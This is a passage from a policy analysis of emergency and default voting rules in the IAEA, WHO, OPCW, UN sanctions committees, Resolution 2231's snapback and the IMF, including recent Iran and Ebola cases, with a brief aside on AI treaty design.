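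The second case arose because Iran had failed since 2019 to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites to the inspectors' satisfaction. After a comprehensive report by Director General Rafael Grossi, the Board again found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Israel had prepared the attack for months, so the timing does not show that the vote caused it. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA and barred inspectors from the bombed sites.

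| Date | Step | For–against–abstaining | Days since the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The Board finds non-compliance | 19–3–11 | 0 |
| 20 November 2025 | The Board requests a report on Iran's compliance | 19–3–12 | 161 |
| 2 March 2026 | Special session on the new war | – | 263 |
| 10 June 2026 | The Board calls for full information and access | 21–3–10 | 363 |
| 9 September 2026 | The Board reports Iran to the Security Council | 23–3–8 | 454 |
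| 27 October 2026 | Grossi addresses the Security Council | – | 502 |

The special session, held two days after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran again, illustrates what the Director General can do without a vote. In a statement, Grossi reported that the agency's emergency centre was operating, that a regional monitoring network was on alert and that radiation levels in neighbouring countries were normal, and urged all sides to show restraint (IAEA, 2026). But the Iranian regulator was not answering the agency's calls, and later that day Grossi told the regular Board meeting that inspectors had not seen Iran's enriched uranium for more than eight months (IAEA, 2026).

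In June, Grossi went further and told the Board that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material at the bombed sites (IAEA, 2026). Inspectors could no longer link their earlier measurements to whatever remained there. The material included about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA normally aims to check such material every month.

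The resolution of 10 June 2026 described access as "essential and urgent", the wording of paragraph 18, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). It left open the possibility of a referral. A Western diplomat explained that the sponsors wanted to keep up diplomatic pressure. Iran still did not let the inspectors in, and the Board took another 91 days to refer the case, compared with 35 days from the same phrase to a referral in 1993.

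The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* notes that the referral needed another resolution after the 2025 finding. This lets governments hold back the referral as a threat while they negotiate, but it also means a longer wait. Two more members voted in favour in September than in June, and two fewer abstained, while Russia, China and Niger voted against both times. Since the Board had the same members at both meetings, some governments had evidently changed their position. Grossi's report of 1 September that Iran still refused any engagement may have helped to persuade them.

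The 35-member Board was not slow once it wanted to act, since it voted eight days after that report. Most of the 454 days passed because its leading members preferred to wait or were themselves at war with Iran. Iran's ambassador argued that the attacks had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Security Council discussed the referral 48 days later. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic, because China and Russia can veto new sanctions. The older UN sanctions had already returned in September 2025 through a separate procedure that was not subject to a veto.

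### One official declares a health emergency

The WHO's emergency powers come from the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states. After the WHO's unauthorised travel warnings during SARS, the members revised the regulations in 2005 and gave the Director-General an explicit power to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". To qualify, an event must be extraordinary, endanger other states through the spread of disease and potentially require a coordinated international response.

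Under Article 12, the Director-General first consults the state where the outbreak is occurring. If they agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency. The Director-General picks the committee's members from a roster of experts, and the affected state can present its case to the committee. The Director-General makes the final decision, and the state cannot block it.

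The Director-General can then issue non-binding temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers or isolating patients. A state may impose stricter measures but must explain them to the WHO if they significantly disrupt international traffic. Under Article 15, temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them, and they may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the declaration. The Assembly normally meets every May, so they can last about two years at most.

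The declaration itself lasts until the Director-General ends it. The polio emergency, declared in May 2014, was still in force in late 2025, and the WHO had renewed its recommendations every few months. The three-month limit on recommendations has therefore forced regular reviews but has not reliably ended emergencies.

### Ebola, mpox and Ebola again

The WHO learned of the West African Ebola outbreak in March 2014 and published Guinea's report on the 23rd. In June, Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity with teams in the region, warned that the epidemic was out of control. Director-General Margaret Chan did not convene the Emergency Committee until 6 August and declared an emergency on 8 August, 138 days after the first public report. By then, four countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

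The committee took only two days, which can't explain the delay. Internal messages that the Associated Press published in 2015 show that senior WHO officials had discussed a declaration in early June. They feared it would anger the affected governments, damage their economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. An independent panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, judged the delay unjustifiable. It also found that nearly a quarter of WHO members had imposed travel bans or other measures that the organisation had not recommended, which helps explain why affected governments fear a declaration.

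Expert advice can also cause delay. During the Ebola outbreak in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, the committee advised against a declaration three times between October 2018 and June 2019. Chan's successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, followed the advice each time and declared an emergency only in July 2019, nearly a year after the outbreak began.

Tedros acted differently on mpox in 2022. In June the committee advised against a declaration. When it met again on 21 July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported it. Some opponents argued that the disease was concentrated in a limited group of countries and that a declaration could increase stigma against gay and bisexual men, who made up most of the patients. Tedros declared an emergency on 23 July, when more than 16,000 people in 75 countries and territories had caught the disease. No Director-General had done so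 before without the committee's support. The emergency ended in May 2023. The decision shows that a Director-General can act even when the committee is divided, but also that one person's assessment can prevail over that of most of the experts.

In June 2024, the World Health Assembly amended the regulations, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. They do not apply to the United States, which rejected them. They add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The Director-General also decides whether to declare one. The Stocking panel had proposed an intermediate alert for outbreaks that fall short of an emergency, but the members did not adopt one.

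Tedros first used the amended rules on 17 May 2026, for an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the text of the declaration, lists eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases in the Congolese province of Ituri and two confirmed cases in Kampala. No approved vaccine or treatment exists for this species of the virus. Tedros found that the outbreak did not amount to a pandemic emergency.

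This time Tedros made the declaration before the committee met. In remarks published by the WHO (2026), he called it the first declaration made in this way and justified it by the need for urgent action. He had consulted both governments, as Article 12 requires. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the decision. Formal temporary recommendations still required its advice, and the WHO issued them on 22 May, according to its *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). To cover the period before then, the WHO had published its own informal advice with the declaration.

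Acting alone therefore saved about two days, but the outbreak had already spread for some time before anyone detected it. Fighting in Ituri had also driven more than 100,000 people from their homes. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that the committee later praised Uganda for bringing transmission under control, with no new cases after 16 July, but expressed grave concern about the Congolese epidemic. By 17 November the WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. The early declaration may have helped Uganda prepare, but it could not supply the vaccine or the security that the response in Ituri lacked. Tedros released $3.9 million from the WHO's emergency fund in the first days.

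The three-month limit worked as intended in this case. The WHO issued a second set of recommendations in late August and announced a third on 27 November (WHO, 2026), each after a committee meeting.

### Speed, neutrality and pressure on one official

The argument for a single first mover is speed and neutrality. One person does not need instructions from 35 capitals and, unlike a state's ambassador, has no national interest to defend. The evidence on speed is mixed. Tedros acted within a day of the latest case counts in 2026 and overruled a hesitant majority in 2022, but Chan waited for months in 2014 under almost the same rules. When only one official can start the procedure, a reluctant official can delay everyone else. This is less of a risk at the IAEA because any member can put a matter on the Board's agenda.

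The evidence for neutrality is better at the IAEA. UNIDIR finds that in the eight cases it covers, no member openly challenged the secretariat's technical findings, even when governments disagreed about what to do. That may overstate the agreement, since accused states often object. Hibbs reports that Iran dismissed the evidence of possible weapons research as fabricated. He nevertheless expected a finding by the secretariat to look less political than one by the Board, and therefore to make consensus easier. But after Blix cited North Korea in 1993, the Board made all five of the further findings that Hibbs counted up to 2011. Directors General have generally preferred to present facts and leave the judgment to the states.

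Neutral officials still depend on others for money. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, and the IAEA has relied heavily on voluntary contributions for its special teams on Iraq, North Korea and Iran. Voluntary contributions also cover most of the WHO's spending. The WHO had cut its budget for outbreaks and crises by about half before Ebola struck in 2014. In January 2026 the United States, the WHO's largest government donor, left the organisation.

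Funders have also put pressure on individuals. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the OPCW, and the member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. Yet in March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, ElBaradei contradicted the United States, the IAEA's largest contributor, by telling the Security Council that documents used to accuse Iraq of buying uranium were not authentic. The United States opposed a third term for him, but the Board granted one in 2005. A large funder can therefore punish a Director General but does not always get its way, and a fixed term with protection against dismissal probably matters as much as a balanced budget.

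Dependence on governments for information is harder to avoid. In the Iraqi, Iranian and Syrian cases, the first signs of a breach came from outside the IAEA. Governments with satellites and spies choose when to share what they know, and the American delay over Syria set the agency back more than half a year. A Director General can check such evidence but cannot easily obtain it independently, so the choice of cases may reflect the priorities of a few intelligence services even when every finding is sound.

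Fear of losing access, however, favours the accused state. According to a later investigation by the Associated Press, WHO officials publicly praised China in January 2020 in the hope of getting more information, while complaining in private that it was withholding data on the new coronavirus. The IAEA faces the same dilemma, as North Korea showed by expelling its inspectors at the end of 2002 and again in 2009. Silence can preserve useful access, but it deprives other members of a warning. A government can exploit this by cooperating just enough to make a report seem rash.

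The wording of reports also depends on personal judgment. In 2004 ElBaradei described South Korea's undeclared enrichment of uranium as a matter of "serious concern", and the Board did not refer it to the Security Council. South Korea's experiments were small and it had reported them itself, so the milder treatment was defensible, but Heinonen observes that such differences can raise doubts about consistency.

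Career ambitions may also affect an official's choices. In May 2026, while the Board was dealing with Iran, the Associated Press described Grossi as one of four candidates for UN Secretary-General. Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate for that post. Three of them sponsored the resolutions against Iran and the other two opposed them. There is no sign that Grossi's candidacy influenced his reports, and the opposing pressures may have cancelled out. But a ban on seeking another international post during the term, or for a period after it, would remove the suspicion of such influence with few drawbacks.

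## Voting rules that let action start or continue unless it is blocked

The IAEA Board can hold a special session at short notice, yet it took 454 days to send its finding on Iran to the Security Council. Under the Board's approval rule, the referral could not go ahead until someone tabled a resolution and a majority voted for it, so governments that preferred to wait did not have to do anything. Under a blocking rule, the referral would have gone ahead unless those governments had gathered enough votes against it before a deadline.

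Making a council smaller does little to prevent silent members from blocking action. In a council of 41 that decides by two thirds of all members, a proposal needs 28 votes, so 14 members can stop it by staying silent. In a council of 15, it needs ten votes, and six silent members can stop it. If the council of 41 instead required two thirds to stop an action, the action would need no votes in favour, and its opponents would have to find 28. The change matters most for members with no firm view, such as those whose small embassies are still waiting for instructions, because their silence would then count towards action.

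### Challenge inspections: twelve hours to object

According to OPCW's *Executive Council*, the Council set up under the Chemical Weapons Convention generally seeks consensus but formally needs two thirds of its members to decide matters of substance. A challenge inspection, which one member state demands on the territory of another, goes ahead unless three quarters of the Council's members vote to stop it.

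*Article IX*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives each of the treaty's 193 parties the right to request a challenge inspection of any place under another party's control. The article encourages states to seek clarification first but does not require it. The Director-General cannot start a challenge inspection.

The requesting state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. It must name the site, the point of entry and the treaty provision at issue, and supply the information behind its suspicion. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and starts preparing the inspection. The Council may discuss the case, but its discussions must not delay the inspectors.

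The Council then has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. Stopping it requires votes from three quarters of the Council's 41 members, which means 31, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 members abstain or stay away. Neither the requesting nor the accused state may vote. If both sit on the Council, only 39 members can vote, but Article IX requires three quarters of "all its members". Read literally, that still means 31 votes, so nine abstentions would be enough for the inspection to go ahead.

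| For | Against | Undecided or absent | Approval rule (28 votes for) | Blocking rule (31 votes against) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 3 | 9 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 27 | 0 | 14 | Stops | Goes ahead |
| 10 | 10 | 21 | Stops | Goes ahead |
| 0 | 30 | 11 | Stops | Goes ahead |
| 5 | 31 | 5 | Stops | Stops |

The first row is a real vote from July 2020, when the Council considered the first formal finding by OPCW staff that a member state, Syria, had used chemical weapons. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the episode. Only three members opposed the decision, but nine abstained, so it passed with one vote to spare.

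How an organ counts absent members can matter as much as the size of the majority it requires. In June 2018 the OPCW's plenary tasked the secretariat with identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Trapp and Tang (2021), in *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*, report 82 votes in favour and 24 against. The proposal passed because the plenary counts only members present and voting. If it counted all 193 members, as the Executive Council counts all 41, the proposal would have needed 129 votes.

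### From the airport to the site

Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets a deadline for nearly every later step. The hours allowed after arrival are counted from when the inspectors reach the point of entry, usually an airport.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Within 1 hour of the request | The Director-General acknowledges it |
| Within 12 hours of the request | The Executive Council can stop the inspection |
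| At least 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General tells the accused state which site the inspectors want to see |
| 12 hours after arrival | The accused state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after arrival | The state has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
| 36 hours after arrival | The state has taken the inspectors to the perimeter |
| 108 hours after arrival | The state has given access inside the requested perimeter |
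| Up to 84 hours from access | The inspection takes place |
| 72 hours after the team returns | The inspectors submit a preliminary report |

An inspection must end within 192 hours, or eight days, of the inspectors' arrival unless the inspected state agrees to extend it. Inspectors get access sooner to plants that the state has already declared to the OPCW. The state must bring them to these plants within 24 hours, and for most of the plants the briefing before access may last no more than three hours.

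The perimeter is the boundary around the area that the inspectors may examine. A state that rejects the requested perimeter must propose one that encloses the whole requested area. The two sides may negotiate for 72 hours after the inspectors reach the location, and if they fail to agree, the state's version becomes final. The inspectors may take air and soil samples along the boundary during the talks. The state must still let them into the area originally requested within the 108 hours, so objecting can only delay their access.

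Once inside, the inspectors have what the treaty calls managed access, under which the state can remove papers, cover equipment, switch off computers or let the inspectors choose only a certain number of buildings at random. It must then make every reasonable effort to show that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected breach. The inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their private cars, so someone could carry out small pieces of evidence.

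After the inspection, the Executive Council reviews the final report and decides whether the accused state broke the treaty and whether the requesting state misused its right. Both states may take part in the review, and the Council can consider making an abusive accuser pay some of the cost. The drafters accepted some unjustified inspections in return for speed, which is reasonable when a mistake means a week of disruption for the host and some risk to its secrets.

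### Why no state has asked for one

No state requested a challenge inspection between the treaty's entry into force in 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor did any state request an investigation of alleged use, which the treaty offers to victims of a chemical attack.

Deterrence is the most favorable explanation for why the procedure has not been used, since a government that expects inspectors within days may decide not to cheat. This may be true of some governments, but nobody can observe violations that did not happen. Deterrence does not explain why no state requested such an inspection in Syria, where OPCW investigators concluded that government forces had used chemical weapons after the country joined the treaty.

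The Council's power to stop an inspection doesn't explain much of states' reluctance to request one either. According to *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019), the Executive Council told the secretariat in September 2013 to inspect any further Syrian site that a member state identified, unless the Director-General thought it unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Council kept no power to stop such an inspection, but no state used the provision.

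The difficulty therefore seems to be getting a state to make the request. Trapp, a chemist who advised the treaty's negotiators and later worked for the OPCW, thinks governments feared excessive political risk and damage to the procedure itself from a badly executed inspection. Trapp and Tang add that a request is an open accusation that could lead to sanctions, and that some countries call it a "measure of last resort". If an inspection finds nothing, a guilty state may also present the report as proof of innocence.

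Fear of retaliation is a plausible reason but harder to document, because governments seldom cite it. An accused state could respond by requesting an inspection of the accuser's own chemical plants or military bases. The 1998 US law that implements the treaty allows the president to refuse an inspection on American soil that may threaten national security, although the treaty contains no such right. The United States was one of the treaty's main sponsors, yet its legislators evidently worried about foreign inspectors at home. A government that reserves the right to refuse inspections is in a weak position to insist on them elsewhere.

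The availability of other routes is the explanation with the clearest support. The OPCW lists special missions to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom that took place without a challenge inspection. After the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, the United Kingdom accused Russia before the Executive Council but asked the OPCW only for technical help in identifying the nerve agent. The Director-General negotiated with the Syrian government to set up two special teams, one to establish whether chemical weapons had been used and one to check Syria's declaration.

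These teams needed Syrian consent, however, and Trapp notes that no organ of member states had negotiated their terms of reference. This left them open to charges of bias and made them slow at critical moments. After the attack on Douma on 7 April 2018, OPCW inspectors reached Damascus on 14 April but did not enter Douma until a week later. By then, the United States, the United Kingdom and France had bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the three states should have requested a challenge inspection instead. On the treaty's timetable, 12 hours' notice and 108 hours to gain access add up to five days, plus travel, though Syria might not have kept to this in the middle of a war.

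Visa and other practical problems could delay inspectors even after the Council has voted within 12 hours, which would make the quick vote of little use. By the end of May 2025, 144 states had issued or promised two-year visas for inspectors or did not require visas, but 29 offered only visas of a year or less, and 20 had given no usable answer. Fifty-one states had not named a point of entry, and more than half had told the OPCW nothing about the radio frequencies that inspectors could use.

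Governments have recently become more willing to use the milder procedures in Article IX. Trapp and Tang found no formal request for clarification through the Executive Council up to 2021. On 5 March 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom submitted one to Russia. OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026) shows that Russia replied by 13 March, within the ten days Article IX allows. France wrote to the OPCW again on 4 May, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). That was the sixtieth day after the request. A state whose concern remains unresolved after 60 days may ask for a special session of the plenary.

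A rule that lets action proceed unless it is blocked can thus overcome a council's hesitation, but not the hesitation of the state that must first request the action. An AI treaty that copied the challenge inspection would have the same weakness. Letting an official start inspections as well might help, although the IAEA's special inspections, which the Director General requests, have also fallen into disuse.

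### Silence in the sanctions committees

Many UN sanctions regimes have a committee of all 15 Security Council members, which decides by consensus whose assets to freeze and which exceptions to allow. To avoid a meeting on every proposal, the committees use a no-objection procedure. The chair circulates the proposal in writing and sets a deadline, often five or ten working days. If no member objects in time, the proposal passes. Other organisations call this a silence procedure.

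Under the no-objection procedure, silence counts as consent, as it does for a challenge inspection. But a single objection stops a proposal, whereas stopping an inspection takes 31 votes in the OPCW's Executive Council. The procedure therefore speeds up only uncontested proposals. A member can also place a "hold" on a proposal, which suspends it while the member seeks more information.

Holds accumulated during the embargo on Iraq. From 1996, Iraq could sell oil to pay for food, medicine and other civilian goods, and the committee reviewed many of the contracts. By mid-2002, holds covered goods worth more than $5 billion. The United States had placed most of them, usually on the ground that the goods might also have military uses. In May 2002, the Security Council changed the default in Resolution 1409, allowing Iraq to import civilian goods unless they appeared on a review list. The committee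 then had to concentrate on the listed goods.

Short deadlines also let mistakes through. In November 2001 the committee on al-Qaeda and the Taliban gave its members 48 hours to object to new names. It listed three Swedish citizens of Somali origin at the request of the United States, and their assets were frozen. Few governments can check foreign intelligence within two days, so the lack of objections was little indication of the quality of the evidence. Sweden, which had no seat on the Council at the time, took up their case, and the committee removed two of them in August 2002. The committee later extended the period for objections to ten working days.

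The Security Council has since made it harder for members of the same committee to block decisions that help people on its list. A government that wants to release frozen money for food, rent or medical care notifies the committee and may go ahead unless the committee decides against it within three working days. Because the committee works by consensus, one member cannot stop the payment alone. Since 2011 an independent Ombudsperson has also been able to recommend removing a name from the list. The name comes off after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep it or a member takes the question to the Security Council, where the ordinary veto applies.

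The World Trade Organization adopted a similar rule in 1995. Under the earlier trade rules, the losing government could block a dispute panel's report. Members now adopt each report unless all of them, including the winning government, agree to reject it. Adoption is therefore practically automatic, although the members formally make the final decision.

### When a measure has no end date

A Security Council measure without an end date continues until the Council adopts another resolution to lift it. A permanent member can therefore keep the measure in place by vetoing that resolution. David Caron, an American international lawyer, called this the "reverse veto" in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993).

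Iraq was the leading case. The trade embargo of August 1990 had no end date. After the war, Resolution 687 tied the end of the ban on Iraqi exports to disarmament, but the Council had to agree that Iraq had disarmed. By the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease the embargo, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The Council lifted it in May 2003, after the invasion and nearly 13 years after adopting it. States that voted for the embargo had in effect given each permanent member a veto over ending it.

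Caron suggested that the Council could write a different voting rule into such resolutions, so that an agreed majority could end a measure even if a permanent member objected. The Council has more often chosen time limits. From 2000 it set end dates for several new sanctions, including a 12-month limit on an arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea. Supporters of such a measure need nine votes and no veto to renew it.

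A measure and its monitoring can end at different times if they have different defaults, as happened with the UN sanctions on North Korea. The sanctions have no end date, so China and Russia could not lift them over American opposition. The mandate of the panel of experts that monitored them lapsed unless the Security Council renewed it, about once a year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, which 13 members supported while China abstained, and the panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions are still in force, but the UN has lost its main independent source of information on who breaks them.

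### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

Resolution 2231, adopted unanimously in July 2015, used the reverse veto for a new purpose. It endorsed Iran's nuclear agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and provided for ending seven earlier resolutions, four of which had imposed or tightened sanctions on Iran. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions quickly if Iran broke the agreement, but under the ordinary rule Russia or China could have vetoed their return.

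The resolution therefore put the opposite question to the vote. A participant in the agreement could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance" by another party. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. Unless the Council adopted such a resolution, the old sanctions would return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. Any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution, even if the other 14 members wanted to keep them lifted.

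Sanctions could return under this right only before 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire. France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notification on 28 August, 51 days before that date. Germany was not on the Council that year but could act as a participant in the agreement. The three governments offered to postpone the return of sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The 30-day period kept running during the negotiations, and Iran did not meet the conditions in time.

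On 19 September the Council voted on the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against and two abstained. The resolution fell five votes short, so the Western vetoes were not needed. A week later a Chinese and Russian draft to extend the arrangement by six months failed by the same count. The sanctions returned at midnight on 27 September. If the three European governments had needed a new resolution to impose them, the same nine members could have provided the nine votes required, but China or Russia could have vetoed it.

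Iran, China and Russia rejected the result. They argued that the European governments had lost the right to complain because they had failed to lift sanctions as promised in 2023 and had not completed the agreement's own dispute procedure. The European governments replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020 and that Resolution 2231 required only a notification by a participant. The resolution's wording supports them on the second point, since the trigger was what the notifying state believed. But this left no neutral body to decide whether the complaint was justified. In October, Iran, China and Russia declared that Resolution 2231 had expired and the sanctions with it.

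An earlier attempt to restore the sanctions had failed because of a dispute over who could start the procedure. The United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018 but sent a notification in August 2020, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members disagreed, and the Council's president refused to put a resolution to the vote. Washington declared the sanctions restored, but other governments carried on as before, and the next US administration withdrew the claim. A procedure that needs no majority can still fail if most members deny that the state that started it had the right to do so.

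The European notification had much wider support, and most Western governments reimposed the sanctions. Enforcement by the UN itself has been harder. The automatic procedure restored the sanctions but did not secure a working panel to go with them, so the panel still needed approval under the ordinary rule, and China and Russia vetoed the draft on it in September 2026. The return of sanctions did not bring the inspectors back either. The snapback kept a veto from protecting Iran, as its designers had wanted, but two permanent members do not accept the outcome.

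Financial institutions have used blocking rules too. For example, the European Central Bank's governing council needs a two-thirds majority to stop a national central bank's emergency lending. The last column of the table shows who benefits when the others do nothing.

| Rule | Who must act | By when | Votes needed | Who gains from inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Security Council resolution | Supporters | No deadline | 9 of 15 and no veto | Governments that prefer to wait |
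| Ordinary decision of the OPCW's Executive Council | Supporters | No deadline | 28 of 41 | Governments that prefer to wait |
| Challenge inspection | Opponents | 12 hours after the Council receives the request | 31 of 41 | The requesting state |
| No-objection procedure | Any opponent | Often 5 or 10 working days | 1 of 15 | The state that made the proposal |
| Release of frozen money for basic needs | Opponents | 3 working days | All 15 | The person on the list |
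| Removal on the Ombudsperson's advice | Those who want to keep the name on the list | 60 days | All 15, or 9 and no veto in the Security Council | The person on the list |
| Sanctions without an end date | Those who want to lift them | No deadline | 9 of 15 and no veto | Those who want to keep the sanctions |
| Sanctions with an end date | Those who want to renew them | The end date | 9 of 15 and no veto | The state under sanctions |
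| Snapback under Resolution 2231 | Those who want sanctions to stay lifted | 30 days after the notification | 9 of 15 and no veto | The state that sent the notification |

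## Emergency powers in financial institutions

Financial crises often leave less time to act than diplomatic ones, because creditors and depositors who expect a collapse withdraw their money, which helps cause it. International lenders may have to commit billions within days. They limit the risk of acting so quickly by requiring high majorities, short terms and later confirmation. The IMF also requires larger majorities for more serious measures.

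### Suspending the IMF's own rules

The IMF's plenary, the Board of Governors, normally meets once a year, while its Executive Board usually meets several times a week. The Executive Board can approve loans by a simple majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*, but major decisions need 70 or 85 per cent. A member's votes depend mainly on its quota, the money it contributes.

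Article XXVII of the IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, applies when an emergency or unforeseen circumstances threaten the organisation's activities. With 85 per cent of the total voting power, the Executive Board can then suspend any of these provisions for up to a year:

- Article V, Sections 2 and 3, which limit the kinds of transaction the IMF may carry out and set the conditions for borrowing.
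- Article V, Section 7, on repayment, which normally falls due three to five years after a loan.
- Article V, Section 8(a)(i) and (e), on the service charge for loans and the duty to pay charges in special drawing rights (SDRs), the IMF's own reserve asset.
- Article VI, Section 2, which lets members use part of their quota to cover outflows of capital.
- Article XI, Section 1, which restricts dealings with non-member countries.
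- Schedule C, paragraph 5, a rule for a system of fixed exchange rates that the IMF does not currently operate.

The IMF can adopt substitute rules while a provision is suspended. The Executive Board can therefore change the terms of lending in an emergency, but not the voting rules or members' duty to supply economic data, because neither is on the list of provisions it can suspend.

Only the Board of Governors can extend a suspension beyond a year. It needs 85 per cent of the votes and a finding that the emergency continues, and it can add at most two years. The Executive Board can end a suspension at any time by a simple majority. A minority can therefore block a suspension or its extension but cannot prevent a majority from ending it, so the IMF has no equivalent of the reverse veto over UN sanctions.

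Blocking a suspension takes just over 15 per cent of the total vote. As in ordinary decisions of the OPCW's Executive Council, abstaining has the same effect as voting against. The United States holds 16.5 per cent, according to the IMF's table of voting power, and can block alone. Japan, China and Germany together hold about 17.5 per cent, so they could also block, though no two of them could. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) summarises Strand and Rapkin's study of possible regional blocs on the Executive Board, which found that the United States kept the most power in nearly every scenario, although a united European bloc could rival it. A small state has much less protection. If it shares a director with other countries, its votes may count towards a suspension it opposes.

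The IMF's original Articles of 1944 were stricter. The Executive Directors could suspend provisions only by unanimous vote and for no more than 120 days. The Governors could then add 240 days by a four-fifths majority. An amendment that took effect in 1978 made the power easier to invoke and allowed suspensions to last much longer. The IMF appears never to have used the power.

The required majority rises most clearly in the IMF's procedure against a member that breaks its obligations. A simple majority is enough to declare the member ineligible to borrow. If the breach continues for a reasonable period, the IMF can suspend the member's voting rights with 70 per cent of the votes. If it still continues, a majority of the governors holding 85 per cent of the votes can expel the member. Before each step, the member must have a chance to state its case orally and in writing. Zimbabwe lost its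 access to loans in September 2001 and its voting rights in June 2003 because of unpaid debts. The IMF began expulsion proceedings that December but never completed them, and Zimbabwe cleared the debts concerned in 2006.

The World Bank's emergency clause is simpler. Under Article VI, Section 5 of its Articles of Agreement, the Executive Directors may temporarily suspend new loans and guarantees in an emergency until the Board of Governors can consider the matter and act. The directors need only an ordinary majority, perhaps because the power is so narrow. They can stop the Bank from taking on new risks but cannot change the terms of existing loans. Only the Governors can end the Bank's operations permanently. The clause sets no deadline for the Governors to meet, so in principle a temporary halt could last for months.

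### A loan to Korea in eight days

Article XXVII lets the IMF change its rules, but a country that is running out of foreign currency mainly needs a quick loan. In September 1995, after the Mexican crisis and a recommendation by the G7 group of large economies, the Executive Board adopted the Emergency Financing Mechanism. Despite its name, the mechanism is a faster procedure and not a separate fund. The IMF's *Summing Up by the Chairman—Emergency Financing Mechanism* (1995) describes these steps:

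1. The IMF's management makes an initial judgment, in consultation with the Board, that a member faces a truly exceptional threat to its financial stability. The member must be ready to negotiate at once and must normally take some measures in advance.
2. Management immediately tells the Board that it intends to use the procedure, and sends a short report on the country's economy as soon as it can.
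3. Staff negotiate a programme of economic policies with the government and brief the Board regularly.
4. Staff aim to send the Board the documents within about five days of reaching agreement.
5. The Board can decide 48 to 72 hours after receiving them.
6. The Board reviews the policies and the reaction of markets, usually within one to two months of approving the loan.

The target is therefore a decision about a week after agreement. The required majority stays the same. Some directors worried that the procedure had no objective criteria for what counts as a crisis, and a number wanted to limit it to crises that could spread to other countries. Most thought such a limit would be too strict.

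South Korea was the largest early test. A series of its industrial conglomerates had gone bankrupt in 1997, leaving the banks with bad loans, and foreign lenders were withdrawing their money. The morning after the Board's vote, Stanley Fischer, the IMF's second-in-command, said the team had found the foreign reserves in an alarming state when it arrived in Seoul, and that the country had been possibly ten days from financial catastrophe (*Press Conference of Stanley Fischer*, 1997).

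| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 November 1997 | Korea announces that it will ask the IMF for help |
| 26 November | The IMF team arrives in Seoul |
| 3 December | The two sides agree on a programme, and Managing Director Michel Camdessus briefs the Board by video |
| 4 December | The Board receives the staff report early in the morning and approves the loan that evening |
| 18 December | Korea elects a new president; the second instalment becomes available |
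| 24 December | Camdessus proposes faster payments as foreign banks extend their loans |
| 30 December | Scheduled date for an extra instalment of about $2 billion |

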